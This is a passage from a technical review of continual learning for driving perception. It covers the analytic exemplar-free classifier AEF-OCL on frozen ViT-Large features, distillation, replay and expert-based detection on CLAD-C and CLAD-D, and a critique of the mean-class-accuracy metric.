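Zhuang and colleagues' method, AEF-OCL (analytic exemplar-free online continual learning), does not need stored pictures because most of the model never changes. It passes each picture through a large pretrained network with fixed weights. Only the linear classifier on top learns, and a formula gives its best weights. AEF-OCL therefore avoids the training steps that normally cause forgetting.

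### From a picture to a score

The pretrained network is ViT-Large, a vision transformer with 304 million weights that was trained on ImageNet. It divides a picture into small patches and relates each patch to all the others. Without its last layer, which predicts an ImageNet class, the network turns each picture into 1,024 numbers, called the frozen features.

A linear classifier adds up the features with fixed weights, which limits the patterns it can detect. With one feature x, its score can only rise or fall along the whole range. Splitting x into two features, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), lets the score rise on both sides of zero. AEF-OCL does this on a large scale. It multiplies the 1,024 features by a matrix of random numbers, drawn once and never trained, and sets every negative result to zero. This gives the classifier 8,192 features.

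The target for each picture is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other five. If the rows of a matrix X hold the features of all pictures and the rows of Y hold their targets, ridge regression finds the weights W that minimise

‖Y − XW‖² + γ‖W‖².

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, so that the classifier doesn't lean too heavily on a pattern that occurs in only a few pictures, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

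W = (XᵀX + γI)⁻¹ XᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix.

### Why the order of the pictures does not matter

XᵀX and XᵀY are sums with one term per picture, so a learner can keep two running totals, add each new picture's terms to them and discard the picture. The totals don't depend on the order of the pictures, so the formula always gives the same weights as joint training of this classifier on all the pictures so far.

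Inverting a matrix with 8,192 rows after every batch would be slow. AEF-OCL instead keeps the inverse itself, R = (XᵀX + γI)⁻¹, and corrects it. When a batch with features X and targets Y arrives, the updates are

R′ = R − RXᵀ(I + XRXᵀ)⁻¹XR

W′ = W + R′Xᵀ(Y − XW).

For a batch of ten, the only matrix left to invert has ten rows. The second line resembles an ordinary training step, since it moves the weights in proportion to the error Y − XW, but R′ replaces the learning rate. R′ reflects all earlier pictures, so it makes the correction small for combinations of features that were common in those pictures and larger for unfamiliar ones.

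One feature and one class are enough to follow an update by hand. Let γ be 1, so that R starts at 1, and let the cyclist weight w start at 0. A cyclist arrives with x = 2 and target 1:

- R becomes 1 − 2 × 2 / (1 + 4) = 0.2.
- w becomes 0 + 0.2 × 2 × (1 − 0) = 0.4.

Then a car arrives with x = 1, and its target for "cyclist" is 0:

- R becomes 0.2 − 0.2² / (1 + 0.2) = 0.167.
- w becomes 0.4 + 0.167 × 1 × (0 − 0.4) = 0.333.

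Joint training on the two objects gives the same weight, and so does starting with the car. The squared features and γ sum to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, the products of features and targets sum to 2, and the weight is 2/6, or about 0.333.

The method doesn't save storage. R has about 67 million entries and takes up 268 megabytes at 32-bit precision, more than twenty times as much as a thousand uncompressed crops of 64 by 64 pixels. The method's advantage over replay is that it doesn't store pictures of people.

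### Filling up the rare classes

An exact solution is still biased towards common classes. If a picture fits a car and a cyclist equally well, the scores that minimise squared error are again about 0.85 for the car and 0.15 for the cyclist, which are the shares of the two classes. *AIR* (2024), a later paper from the same group, describes the ordinary ridge classifier as biased and reports severe losses on uneven data.

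In the small example, w was 0.4 after the first cyclist, so that cyclist's score was 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If ten cars with x = 1 follow, w falls to 2/15 and the cyclist's score to 0.27. Joint training on the same eleven objects would give the same score, so an old answer can get worse without any forgetting in the technical sense.

To correct this, AEF-OCL generates artificial features. For each class it keeps a count n, the running mean μ of each of the 1,024 frozen features, and the running mean ν of their squares. A new value f changes the mean to f/n + μ(n − 1)/n, and ν changes in the same way with f² in place of f. The variance is then (ν − μ²) × n/(n − 1). For a feature with the values 2, 4 and 6, μ is 4, ν is 18.67 and the variance is 4.

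The method uses these figures to draw artificial features for each class from a normal distribution (a bell curve) until every class has as many examples as the largest one. The artificial features pass through the same random layer and update as real ones. With the class counts from the CLAD paper's appendix, the finished stream would need 39,479 artificial examples on top of 22,249 real ones, including 10,067 artificial tricycles on top of 221 real ones. In the small example, adding nine artificial cyclists with x = 2 would make the classes equal in size and bring the score back up from 0.27 to 0.78.

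The artificial features are added only to a separate, balanced copy of the classifier, which makes the predictions. The original is updated with real features only, because early estimates of a class's mean and variance can be poor, and their errors would otherwise stay in the totals permanently. When Zhuang and colleagues updated the balanced copy instead, the score was lower at every value of γ they tried. They also scaled the estimated spread of the features up and down, and got the best results when they left it roughly as estimated.

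Reweighting would balance the classes more simply, and the ridge solution would still be exact. Because class sizes keep changing, the learner would need to keep separate totals for each class, which means storing six large matrices instead of one. Zhuang and colleagues did not try this, so it is unclear whether their gain comes purely from balance or partly from the variation in the artificial features.

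### What the scores show

All the methods in their comparison start from the same ViT-Large. The scores are AMCA in per cent.

| Method | How it limits forgetting | Stored samples | AMCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-GEM | Alters training steps that would raise the loss on stored samples | 1,000 | 41.61 |
| EWC | Penalises changes to important weights | 0 | 51.60 |
| ACIL | Exact classifier, no balancing | 0 | 55.01 |
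| DS-AL | As ACIL, with a second classifier for the remaining errors | 0 | 55.64 |
| GKEAL | Exact classifier based on similarity to reference points | 0 | 56.75 |
| LwF | Penalises answers that move away from those of the earlier model | 0 | 61.02 |
| AEF-OCL | Exact classifier with artificial features | 0 | 66.32 |

ACIL uses the same random layer as AEF-OCL, so the 11.3-point gap between them is a fairly clean measure of what the artificial features add, although each method has only one reported score. ACIL's result may be the most informative in the table. Its classifier matches joint training at every test, so none of its errors come from forgetting, yet it scored six points below LwF, which has no such guarantee. On this stream, bias towards cars can make a classifier do badly even when it has forgotten nothing.

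A-GEM is a poor representative of replay, so its result in the table is weak evidence against replay in general. A-GEM also did badly on this data in the comparison by Graffieti and colleagues, whose own method gained a lot from a class-balanced memory. No method in the table has such a memory. Zhuang and colleagues also trained the gradient-based methods with a learning rate of 0.1, ten times the rate of the 2021 winner. This rate may have suited some of them badly.

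### What "no forgetting" covers

The guarantee applies only to the linear classifier. *An Impossibility Result for ETF Target Geometry* (2026), a theoretical paper on this family of methods, likewise describes the guarantee as meaning only that the recursion computes the ridge solution exactly. If the frozen network produces nearly the same features for a cyclist in the dark as for a pedestrian in the dark, a classifier trained jointly on those features can't tell them apart either. Matching joint training on frozen features is a weaker result than matching joint training of the whole network.

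Artificial features, like reweighting, cannot supply the missing night-time tricycles. Given the counts in the appendix, all 10,067 artificial tricycles would come from a distribution fitted to daytime tricycles.

Classes with a few night examples have a subtler problem. Most of the stream's pedestrians appear by day, and the method fits a single bell curve to day and night together. If their features form two clusters, the mean lies between them, closer to the daytime one, and many artificial pedestrians will not resemble real ones from either day or night. The method also draws each feature independently, although real features vary together because darkness probably changes many of them at once. An artificial pedestrian can therefore combine some feature values typical of night with others typical of day.

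Zhuang and colleagues checked their assumption by plotting one feature for every class and six features for cars, and the curves looked roughly normal. They did not plot day and night separately, and plots of this kind cannot show whether features vary together. The paper gives no accuracy for individual classes or for night scenes, so readers cannot tell whether the method recognises tricycles or pedestrians after dark.

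### Why the score has no place in the 2021 ranking

A score of 66.3% would have come second in the 2021 challenge, but ViT-Large is far over the challenge's size limit. It needs about 62 billion operations per picture, compared with roughly 4 billion for a ResNet-50, and a car would have to do this computation for every object it classifies. The rules also barred heavy computation just before a test, which may rule out sampling tens of thousands of artificial features.

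It is also unclear which images produced the score. The results section doesn't name an evaluation set, while the pseudo-code tests the classifier on validation data. Verwimp and colleagues supply the validation and test sets through separate functions, so the score could have come from either. The results of Kurniawan and colleagues showed that this choice can change a score by more than the gap between AEF-OCL and the winner.

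The Bologna team's fully trained ResNet-50 with a balanced memory scored higher on both sets, so Zhuang and colleagues' result is not evidence that a large frozen network beats a small trained one, whichever set they used. To find out how much freezing lowers the score, someone would have to train ViT-Large on the stream with a balanced memory.

### Why frozen features did worse in 2022

When Graffieti and colleagues froze their ResNet-50, its score fell to 47.9%. Class balance can't fully explain why AEF-OCL did better, because the frozen ResNet-50 had a balanced replay memory. ACIL, which uses no balancing, also scored seven points higher than the frozen ResNet-50, though possibly on different images.

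Better features are a likely cause. The thesis *Dissecting Continual Learning a Structural and Data Analysis* (2023) compared vision transformers with ResNets trained on the same data and found that the transformers' features were more powerful in online learning. ViT-Large is also much bigger than a ResNet-50.

How the classifier was trained probably mattered too. Graffieti and colleagues trained theirs with a single pass of gradient steps, which may have left it far from the best weights for its features. The ridge formula gives the least-squares optimum directly, and the random layer gives the classifier more features to use. There is a hint of this in their own comparison, which included SLDA, an older method that also computes a linear classifier from frozen features. They judged that it "performs fairly" on the driving data.

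Normalisation is a third possible explanation. A ResNet-50 has batch normalisation layers, and if these kept using the statistics of each batch of ten, its features would have changed with the traffic in the pictures even though its weights were fixed. ViT-Large normalises each picture separately. Running AEF-OCL on a ResNet-50 would help to distinguish these explanations, but Zhuang and colleagues report results only for ViT-Large.

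### Adapting the network a little

*LibContinual* suggests that, with large pretrained models, the main difficulty in many problems is finding and combining features the model already has, not learning new ones. Most of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 support the more qualified view that frozen features work well after some adaptation to the task.

*Adapt before Continual Learning* (2025) adapts the pretrained network before applying an existing continual learning method. One such method, RanPAC, closely resembles ACIL, with a random projection and a linear classifier computed from running totals. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image networks often get wrong, adaptation raised RanPAC's final accuracy from 54.6% to 59.0%. The other five methods in that test gained between 2.4 and 5.7 points.

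Adapting features to the task seems to help most when classes differ only in detail. *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* (2026) keeps a frozen general network and adds a second branch specialised for the task. This method beat LoRanPAC, an earlier closed-form method, by 20.1 points at telling car models apart and by 6.2 points on aircraft. *Scalable Analytic Classifiers with Associative Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) found that 500 steps of fine-tuning added details that a frozen network's features lacked. For CLIP, a widely used network, this helped a lot with car models but hardly at all with the everyday categories of CIFAR-100.

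CLAD-C has only six classes, and most of them look quite different in daylight, so frozen features may be good enough for clear pictures. But a cyclist and a tricycle differ in finer ways, and small dark crops are unlike most ImageNet photographs. *Gated Adaptation for Continual Learning in Human Activity Recognition* (2026) adds small trainable gates to a frozen network, using data from wearable sensors instead of cameras. On one dataset, final accuracy was 77.7% with the network frozen and 64.9% with it trainable, because the trainable network forgot more. According to the paper, though, freezing is likely to lose more accuracy than the gates can recover if the new data is very different from the pretraining data, which is a risk for CLAD-C too.

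*Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization* (2026) also gives theoretical support for freezing features. It shows that freezing most weights works better than retraining all of them when the best weights for successive tasks are close together. Nobody has measured how close they are for day and night driving.

Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to adapt the large network to traffic while the stream is running. An engineer could adapt it beforehand by training it on night-time road scenes from other cities and then freezing it. The 2021 rules excluded this, but a carmaker doesn't have to follow them.

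Adaptation does not remove the need for balance. *Temporal Imbalance of Positive and Negative Supervision in Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) found that even with a frozen transformer, images of common classes lower the scores of rare ones too much. Its corrected loss improved accuracy on rare classes in imbalanced datasets of birds, food and artistic renderings. In object detection, *CL-CLIP* (2026) reports that a strong pretrained network without protection against forgetting scored about 68% mean average precision after new classes were added, while older methods built on a ResNet-50 reached 71% to 76%. The methods differ in other ways, but the result fits the paper's conclusion that better pretraining alone does not prevent forgetting.

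High scores from large pretrained models also need checking against the pretraining data, which *CLDyB* warns may already contain the test images. The paper also warns that scores on the usual tests are now too high to tell methods apart. It searched 26 datasets for task sequences that current methods find difficult, and nine leading methods tended to do poorly on them. Such overlap between pretraining and test images is unlikely to explain AEF-OCL's 66.3%, since its network trained only on ImageNet. It would be harder to rule out for a newer model trained on billions of web images, because SODA10M has been public since 2021.

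## Detecting objects in whole images

Unlike a classifier, a detector has to locate a cyclist before it can classify them. Many detectors work in two stages. A backbone network turns the image into features, and a region proposal network uses these to propose boxes that probably contain an object. A classification head then gives each box a class or the label "background", along with a confidence. The detector can miss a cyclist at either stage. The region proposal network may propose no box that fits, or the classification head may label the box "background" or detect the cyclist with too little confidence for the car to act on.

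### How mean average precision works

A detected box counts as correct if it has the right label and its overlap with the true box reaches a set threshold. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 20 pixels wide and 60 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 5 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 900 pixels and together cover 1,500, so the overlap is 0.6. A shift of 7 pixels lowers it to 0.48, so with a threshold of 0.5 the box counts as a false detection and the pedestrian as missed. The same 7-pixel shift on a truck 200 pixels wide would leave an overlap of 0.93.

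Average precision also takes account of confidence. Suppose the test images contain four cyclists, and a detector reports five boxes labelled "cyclist". From most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are right. It is 100% when the detector finds the first and second cyclists, and 75% when it finds the third. The detector never finds the fourth cyclist, who counts as 0%. The average of these four numbers, 69%, is the average precision for cyclists. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of these scores over all classes.

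A second detector might report seven boxes that alternate between right and wrong, starting with a right one. It finds all four cyclists but raises three false alarms, and it scores 71%. The first detector scores almost the same but misses a quarter of the cyclists.

### Four tasks with very few cyclists in one of them

CLAD-D, the detection half of the CLAD benchmark, divides labelled SODA10M images into four tasks, which a detector learns in the order shown below. Verwimp and colleagues allow many passes through each task's images. At test time, the detector should receive no information about which task an image belongs to. The final score is the average mAP across the four tasks after all training, with an overlap threshold of 0.5.

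| Task | Training images | Cyclists, training | Cyclists, test | Pedestrians, training | Pedestrians, test | Tricycles, training | Tricycles, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. City streets, clear day | 4,470 | 5,885 | 2,104 | 4,397 | 1,298 | 202 | 64 |
| 2. Motorway, day | 1,329 | 11 | 110 | 30 | 569 | 1 | 25 |
| 3. Night | 1,479 | 508 | 1,169 | 628 | 3,377 | 4 | 63 |
| 4. Rain, day | 524 | 285 | 396 | 84 | 776 | 5 | 10 |

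During the motorway task, the detector trains repeatedly on the same 1,329 images, which contain 11 cyclists. The night task then provides only four tricycles for training, against 63 in the test set. As in CLAD-C, the test set is also much darker than the training data. Night images contain 12% of the pedestrians in the training data and 56% of those in the test set.

The validation set is too small to measure some classes. It has no tricycles at night, and only four cyclists and one pedestrian on the motorway. If the score skips classes with no objects, five classes remain on the motorway, so finding or missing that one pedestrian can change the motorway score by 20 points and the final average by 5. This may partly explain why the motorway score in *2nd Place Solution for SODA10M Challenge 2021* (Acharya and Kanan, 2021) ranged from 44.0% to 54.5% across training settings.

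### The winning entry

According to Verwimp and colleagues, the fine-tuning baseline scored 59.8% on CLAD-D. The three best entries in the 2021 challenge scored 74.7%, 61.5% and 59.0%, so the second did only slightly better than the baseline and the third did slightly worse.

*Technical Report for ICCV 2021 Challenge SSLAD-Track3B* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2022) describes the winning entry, which uses distillation to discourage the network from changing its outputs while it learns something new. Before each task, the method makes a copy of the detector, called the teacher, which stays fixed throughout the task, unlike the teacher used in self-training. The other copy, the student, trains on the new images and their labels, and its loss includes a penalty for differing from the teacher on the same image. Li and colleagues compared the internal features of the two copies on 250 stored images,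 the most the rules allowed, and gave the penalty 20 times the weight of the ordinary loss.

They measured forgetting as the share of a task's score that the detector had lost by the end. A detector that scored 70% on city streets just after learning them and 60% after the last task would have lost 10/70 of its score, or 14.3%. The table shows their validation results, with forgetting averaged over the first three tasks.

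| Detector | Backbone | Distillation | Extra head for night | Mean score (%) | Forgetting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | No | No | 54.80 | 4.97 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | No | No | 54.22 | 17.76 |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-101 | Yes | No | 58.00 | 14.32 |
| Cascade R-CNN | Swin Transformer | No | No | 72.67 | 2.94 |
| Cascade R-CNN | Swin Transformer | Yes | No | 72.99 | 1.65 |
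| Cascade R-CNN | Swin Transformer | Yes | Yes | 75.11 | 0.46 |

Replacing the ResNet-101 with a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, cut forgetting from 14.3% to 1.7%. Verwimp and colleagues give these figures as mAP points, but under the formula they are percentages of the earlier score. The ResNet-101 was an unusually bad baseline, since the smaller ResNet-50 lost only 5.0%.

Li and colleagues credit the transformer's more general features and its lack of batch normalisation. Pretraining it on ImageNet with many altered versions of the images may have helped too. In *Principles of Forgetting in Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Kalb and Beyerer (2023) studied a related problem, labelling every pixel of a scene in bad weather. They traced most of the forgetting to changes in the simplest visual features, and found that pretraining and altered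 images greatly reduced it.

*Severity of Catastrophic Forgetting in Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Witte, Schuster and colleagues, 2023) later found a much smaller advantage for the Swin Transformer on SODA10M. Faster R-CNN, trained on daytime images and then on nighttime ones, lost 19.6% of its daytime score with a ResNet-50 and 14.8% with a Swin Transformer. The architecture helps, but it probably does not account for all of the winner's improvement.

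The extra head for night, which added about two points, works only if the detector receives the task label of each test image, which Verwimp and colleagues meant to withhold. The final scores are also somewhat uncertain. The CLAD paper lists 74.7% for Li and colleagues and 61.5% for Acharya and Kanan, but the teams themselves report test scores of 70.8% and 55.7%. Their validation scores, 75.1% and 63.3%, are closer to the CLAD paper's figures, so its ranking may come from the small validation set.

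On the test set, the winner scored 88.4% for cars, 78.2% for cyclists, 73.8% for pedestrians and 35.0% for tricycles. The average of 70.8% therefore does not show how badly the detector does on tricycles. Li and colleagues do not break the class scores down by task, so readers cannot tell how well the detector finds cyclists at night.

### Storing images rich in rare road users

Acharya and Kanan also tried distillation but got better results by replaying stored images with their labels. They noticed that pedestrians, cyclists and tricycles become rarer after the first task, so they stored the images that contained the most of them. With a limit of 250 stored images, they could add 83 at each of the last three tasks. They did not compare this choice with random storage. The third team tried storing the images with the most tricycles, which did worse than random storage.

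A detector's memory is harder to balance than a classifier's because it stores whole images. The average city image in CLAD-D has nearly five cars and just over one cyclist, so storing an extra cyclist usually means storing several cars as well.

Keeping the images at full resolution helped more clearly, raising Acharya and Kanan's average validation score from 56.1% to 59.9%, because the detector had been missing or mislabelling small objects. Joint training at the lower resolution reached 65.6%, and fine-tuning reached 55.4%.

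They then estimated how much mAP would rise if they corrected each kind of error separately. Correcting wrong labels on well-placed boxes would add 14.4 points, finding objects the detector had missed entirely would add 4.9, and moving badly placed boxes would add 3.3. The detector labelled 322 cyclists as pedestrians and 208 pedestrians as cyclists. Wrong labels were a bigger problem than missed objects by this measure, but mAP does not reflect how dangerous each error is.

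Replay remains useful in newer work. *Incremental Object Detection with Prompt-based Methods* (2025) tested detectors that learn new conditions through visual prompts, which are small sets of learned values that steer a pretrained network. Combining these prompts with replay of a small part of the old data gave the best results.

### When the teacher is wrong

Distillation is especially useful when new images contain old objects without labels. If an engineer adds a class for scooters and labels only scooters, training treats the cyclists in those images as background. The teacher model can still recognise the cyclists and supply the missing labels. CLAD-D labels all six classes in every task, which may be why distillation helped less than replay in the second team's tests.

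Distillation also passes on the teacher's mistakes. Verwimp, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Re-examining Distillation for Continual Object Detection*, taught a detector ten classes of everyday objects and then ten more, using distillation. The detector misclassified 17.9% of the objects it detected from the new classes, and 84% of those wrong labels were old classes. The teacher had never learned the new classes and had confidently labelled objects from them as something else.

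The method corrects this in two ways. It ignores the teacher wherever a suggested box overlaps a newly labelled object by more than half. For the remaining boxes, it uses the gentler Huber loss, which grows linearly rather than quadratically when the student's and teacher's scores differ by a large amount. For a difference of 10, half the square is 50, while the Huber loss is 9.5 if it switches from quadratic to linear at a difference of 1.

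Fast detectors that skip the proposal stage need another adjustment. YOLOv8 predicts 8,400 boxes for each image, most of them meaningless, so a student that copied them all would learn a lot of noise. *Teach YOLO to Remember* (De Monte, Dalle Pezze and Susto, 2025) weights the teacher's box positions by the teacher's confidence that each box contains an object. With a class-balanced memory, this method beat earlier ones by 2.1% and 2.9% mAP on two collections of everyday photographs.

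### Separate experts for day and night

*Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (Muralidhara, Schuster and Stricker, 2025) uses separate detectors for day and night, as Jeon and colleagues did. Its images come from SHIFT, a simulated driving dataset. The researchers trained a small autoencoder for each condition to choose between the detectors. An autoencoder compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it, and it is most accurate on the kind of image it was trained on. The system runs every autoencoder on each new image and picks the detector whose autoencoder makes the smallest error.

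| Method on SHIFT | mAP, day (%) | mAP, night (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, day then night | 28.76 | 35.29 |
| Separate experts, chosen automatically | 36.15 | 33.77 |
| Joint training | 36.41 | 34.24 |

The autoencoders distinguished day from night almost perfectly, so the experts kept nearly all their daytime ability. The fine-tuned model lost about a fifth of its daytime ability. It did better at night, however, probably because it could build on what it had learned from daytime images, while the night expert started without that training.

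The effect of choosing the wrong expert is known only for semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. It is usually scored by the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class, averaged over classes. On Dark Zurich, a set of real night images, an expert for bad conditions scored 50.6%, and one trained only on good daytime conditions scored 11.5%. On a second set of night images, the scores were 55.8% and 19.2%. The system chose the right expert for every image in both sets, so it avoided the lower scores.

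With five conditions in SHIFT, the system chose the correct expert only 77% of the time, yet the average segmentation score hardly changed. Most errors were between similar conditions, where either expert would work. The accuracy of this choice is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which conditions the system confuses.

Storing a full network for every condition also takes a lot of space. *MILE* (Muralidhara, Stricker and Schuster, 2026) avoids this much as KROMA does, by adding a small set of weights for each condition to one frozen network. A layer's weights W become W + BA, where only the narrow matrices B and A are trainable. If W is 1,024 by 1,024 and B and A are 16 wide, training adjusts 32,768 numbers instead of about a million. Each expert increases the network's total number of weights by about 5%.

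MILE selects an expert by comparing an image's features with the average features of each condition's training images. The main test was segmentation of real street scenes, first in clear daytime weather, then in fog, rain and snow, and finally at night.

| Method | Clear day (%) | Night (%) | Average over five conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 63.26 | 50.93 | 58.85 |
| MILE | 71.21 | 49.95 | 64.14 |
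| MILE, always given the right condition | 71.21 | 49.95 | 64.42 |
| Joint training | 72.29 | 52.19 | 66.85 |

Choosing the wrong expert lowered MILE's score by 0.28 points on average and by about one point in snow, where the loss was largest. It did not lower the night score. These results reflect the few errors MILE made in the test and do not show how badly its daytime expert would do in the dark. MILE scored slightly lower at night than fine-tuning, which ended its training on night images.

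Neither the SHIFT nor the MILE results include separate scores for pedestrians or cyclists. The wrong expert might miss mostly sky and road surface, or mostly people, and the averages cannot show which.

### Teaching a detector about glare and fog

In *VLM-C4L*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) keep a single detector and add unusual cases to its training. They start with the detector trained on Waymo, a large collection of driving scenes. They then use CLIP, a network that can compare images with text, to search a collection of rare road scenes for pictures matching descriptions of glare or fog. This produced 1,202 images with glare and 2,509 with fog, which they checked by hand.

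The detector trains on 40% of these images, plus altered versions for variety, and replays 10,000 ordinary Waymo images. The method also saves unusual images for later replay if the detector's predictions change when the image is slightly altered. The third-placed team in the CLAD-C challenge measured uncertainty the same way.

The average precision of a detector called Sparse R-CNN rose from 14.6% to 32.5% in glare and from 16.7% to 30.7% in fog, but fell by 1.7 points, to 34.7%, on ordinary Waymo scenes. A second detector also improved in both conditions and lost 2.2 points on ordinary scenes. Storing 20,000 ordinary images instead of 10,000 preserved more of the precision on ordinary scenes but reduced the gains in glare and fog.

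Much of the improvement came from the altered images. With a random split into training and test images, Sparse R-CNN scored 20.4% in glare without the altered images and 29.7% with them. The full method, which uses CLIP to make the split more even, reached 32.5%. This further gain is hard to interpret because changing the split may also change the test images.

The system does not choose an expert on the road, so a selection error can only happen earlier, when CLIP selects the training images. If CLIP misses a type of glare, the detector gets no extra training on it, and checking the selected images by hand would not reveal the gap. Hu and colleagues report no separate results for cyclists or pedestrians, although Waymo labels both.

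### Is forgetting milder in detection?

Verwimp and colleagues observed that fine-tuning on CLAD-D caused less severe forgetting than is typical in classification. However, most of the classification tests they had in mind introduce new classes and never return to old ones, while CLAD-D keeps the same six classes and changes the conditions. The result therefore does not show that detection itself is easier to retain. Comparing CLAD-D with CLAD-C does not settle whether it is, because they use different scores and CLAD-C allows only one pass through the data.

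Witte and colleagues tested both kinds of change on detectors. Four detectors lost between 15% and 27% of their daytime score when they moved from day to night on SODA10M. On BDD100K, a set of American road scenes, the researchers taught a detector nine classes and then trained it with labels for pedestrians only. Average precision fell to zero for all nine old classes, including riders and bicycles.

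Missing labels cannot be the main cause of forgetting in Witte and colleagues' experiment. Training treats every unlabelled bicycle as background, so they used the true boxes to cancel the penalty for detecting old objects, but the detector still forgot the old classes. *DuET* (Monga, Chudasama and colleagues, 2025) also reports severe forgetting in earlier methods when classes and conditions changed together, for example from cars and trucks at night to other road users by day.

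The part of the detector that finds objects seems to forget less than the part that names them. In Verwimp and colleagues' experiments on everyday objects, a region proposal network trained with distillation proposed suitable boxes for more than 98% of the labelled objects from both the old and new classes. Without any protection against forgetting, the classification head forgot nearly all the old classes. Even with a suitable box, the detector still misses a cyclist if the head labels that box "background".

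The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that detectors forget moderately when the light or weather changes and all classes keep their labels, and severely when they learn new classes without labels for the old ones. None of these studies directly compared a classifier and a detector by training both on the same stream under the same rules. *RICO* (2025) provides two newer detection tests, one with changing conditions and one with a growing list of classes, but it does not make that comparison either.

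Task order also matters. On BDD100K, Witte and colleagues found more forgetting when tasks went from the most common condition to the rarest. When the most common condition came last, the detector often improved on earlier ones. CLAD-D starts with by far its largest task and ends with its smallest, so a different order might cause less forgetting.

The motorway task is the most worrying part of CLAD-D for cyclists, because they almost disappear from the training data while it lasts. Most of its images contain no cyclists, so the detector is at least not learning to treat them as background. Measuring the average precision for cyclists before and after the task would show how much the detector forgets about them, but the published results give class scores only at the end of training.

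## Mean class accuracy: what the score measures and what it hides

Most published results on CLAD-C are a single percentage, the average mean class accuracy (AMCA). It is the average of 36 accuracies, one for each of the six classes at each of the six tests, so very different models can get the same score.

### From plain accuracy to AMCA

Let n(c) be the number of test objects in class c, and r(c) the number of these that the model classifies correctly. Plain accuracy divides all correct answers by all objects:

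plain accuracy = Σ r(c) / Σ n(c).

Mean class accuracy starts with the accuracy of each class, A(c) = r(c) / n(c), and averages these over the C classes:

mean class accuracy = (1/C) × Σ A(c).

Other fields call mean class accuracy "balanced accuracy" or "macro-averaged recall", as *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) explains. Recall is the share of a class's members that the model classifies correctly.

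Verwimp and colleagues define AMCA by repeating this at every test time t and averaging again:

AMCA = (1 / (|T| × C)) × Σ Σ A(t, c),

where |T| is the number of tests and the sums run over all tests and classes. Graffieti and colleagues print the formula with |T| + C in place of |T| × C. With six tests and six classes, a perfect model would then score 36/12, or 300%, so this must be a misprint.

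The CLAD paper's tables list 46,915 test objects, of which 24,818 are cars. The table below applies both scores to some imaginary models.

| Model | Plain accuracy | Mean class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "car" | 52.9% | 16.7% |
| Recognises every car and truck, and nothing else | 76.5% | 33.3% |
| Recognises everything except cyclists | 93.6% | 83.3% |
| Recognises everything except tricycles | 99.6% | 83.3% |

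A classifier with no skill gets a mean class accuracy of 1/C, where C is the number of classes, however uneven the classes are. *Affective Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2020) counts this as an advantage of the score. On CLAD-C, which has six classes, a classifier with no skill gets 16.7%. Its plain accuracy would depend on the share of cars in the test set.

### The case for equal weights

Mean class accuracy weights every class equally, so good results on cars cannot make up for failure on rare classes. A model that never recognises a tricycle loses 16.7 points of mean class accuracy but only 0.4 points of plain accuracy. Verwimp and colleagues chose equal weights for this reason, and the choice affects which methods look worthwhile. When Graffieti and colleagues used a class-balanced replay memory, for example, their AMCA rose far more than their plain accuracy.

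Equal weights also make the score less dependent on where the test images come from. Suppose a model recognises 95% of cars and trucks and 60% of each other class, on every road. Its plain accuracy on the CLAD-C test set would be 93% on motorways and 83% on city streets, because cars and trucks make up a larger share of the objects on motorways. Its mean class accuracy would be 71.7% on both.

Averaging over several tests has a separate justification. Many continual learning papers report backward transfer, the change in accuracy on a task between when the model has learned it and the end of training. Verwimp and colleagues object that a method can improve this number by learning the task badly, because there is then less accuracy to lose. They would prefer to test the model continuously and use the area under the accuracy curve, but they consider that too computationally demanding and regard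 a few well-chosen tests as a reasonable approximation.

### Night-time failures

The accuracy of a class is calculated over its day and night objects together, in whatever proportion the test set contains them. The CLAD-C test set has 1,775 cyclists by day and 1,225 at night. Suppose a model recognises 90% of both, and further training then halves its accuracy at night to 45%. It still recognises 2,149 of the 3,000 cyclists, or 71.6%. Accuracy for cyclists has dropped by 18.4 points. Mean class accuracy has dropped by a sixth of that, 3.1 points, which is about the gap between first and second place in the 2021 challenge, even though the model now misses more than half of the cyclists at night.

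The share of each class that appears at night can also make one class look harder than another when it isn't. If a model recognised 90% of every class by day and 60% at night, its class accuracy would be 84.5% for trucks and 71.5% for pedestrians. The whole difference comes from the test set, where 18% of the trucks but 62% of the pedestrians appear at night. An engineer who saw only the class figures might collect more pictures of pedestrians when the model needed more night pictures.

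Only 13 of the 401 pedestrians in the validation set appear in daylight, so a model that lost all ability to recognise pedestrians by day would lose only 3.2 points of accuracy on that class and half a point of mean class accuracy.

### A failing class behind a good average

A model that scores 80% on all six classes has the same mean as one that scores 96% on five and never recognises a cyclist. Zhuang and colleagues write that AMCA requires considerable accuracy on both common and rare classes, which they call the model's "non-discrimination". Failure on a rare class lowers the score, but a model can fail on one and still score well. A model that never recognised a tricycle could match their 66.3% if it averaged 79.6% on the other five classes.

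A mean over six classes guarantees a minimum accuracy for each class only when the mean is very high. It must exceed 83.3% to guarantee that every class is above zero, and reach 98.3% to guarantee that every class is at least 90%. Even joint training, at about 80%, is below the first threshold, and no CLAD-C result discussed so far comes close to the second. Knowing how well a model recognizes cyclists therefore requires its accuracy on that class.

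### Early tests and late tests

AMCA gives the test after the first day the same weight as the test after the last night. Suppose one learner's mean class accuracy over the six tests is 50, 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80%, and another's is 75, 72, 69, 66, 62 and 58%. The second learner has the higher AMCA, 67.0% to 66.7%, even though its accuracy falls from each test to the next and ends 22 points lower than the first learner's. The early scores matter if the car is on the road throughout, but not if an engineer releases the model only at the end.

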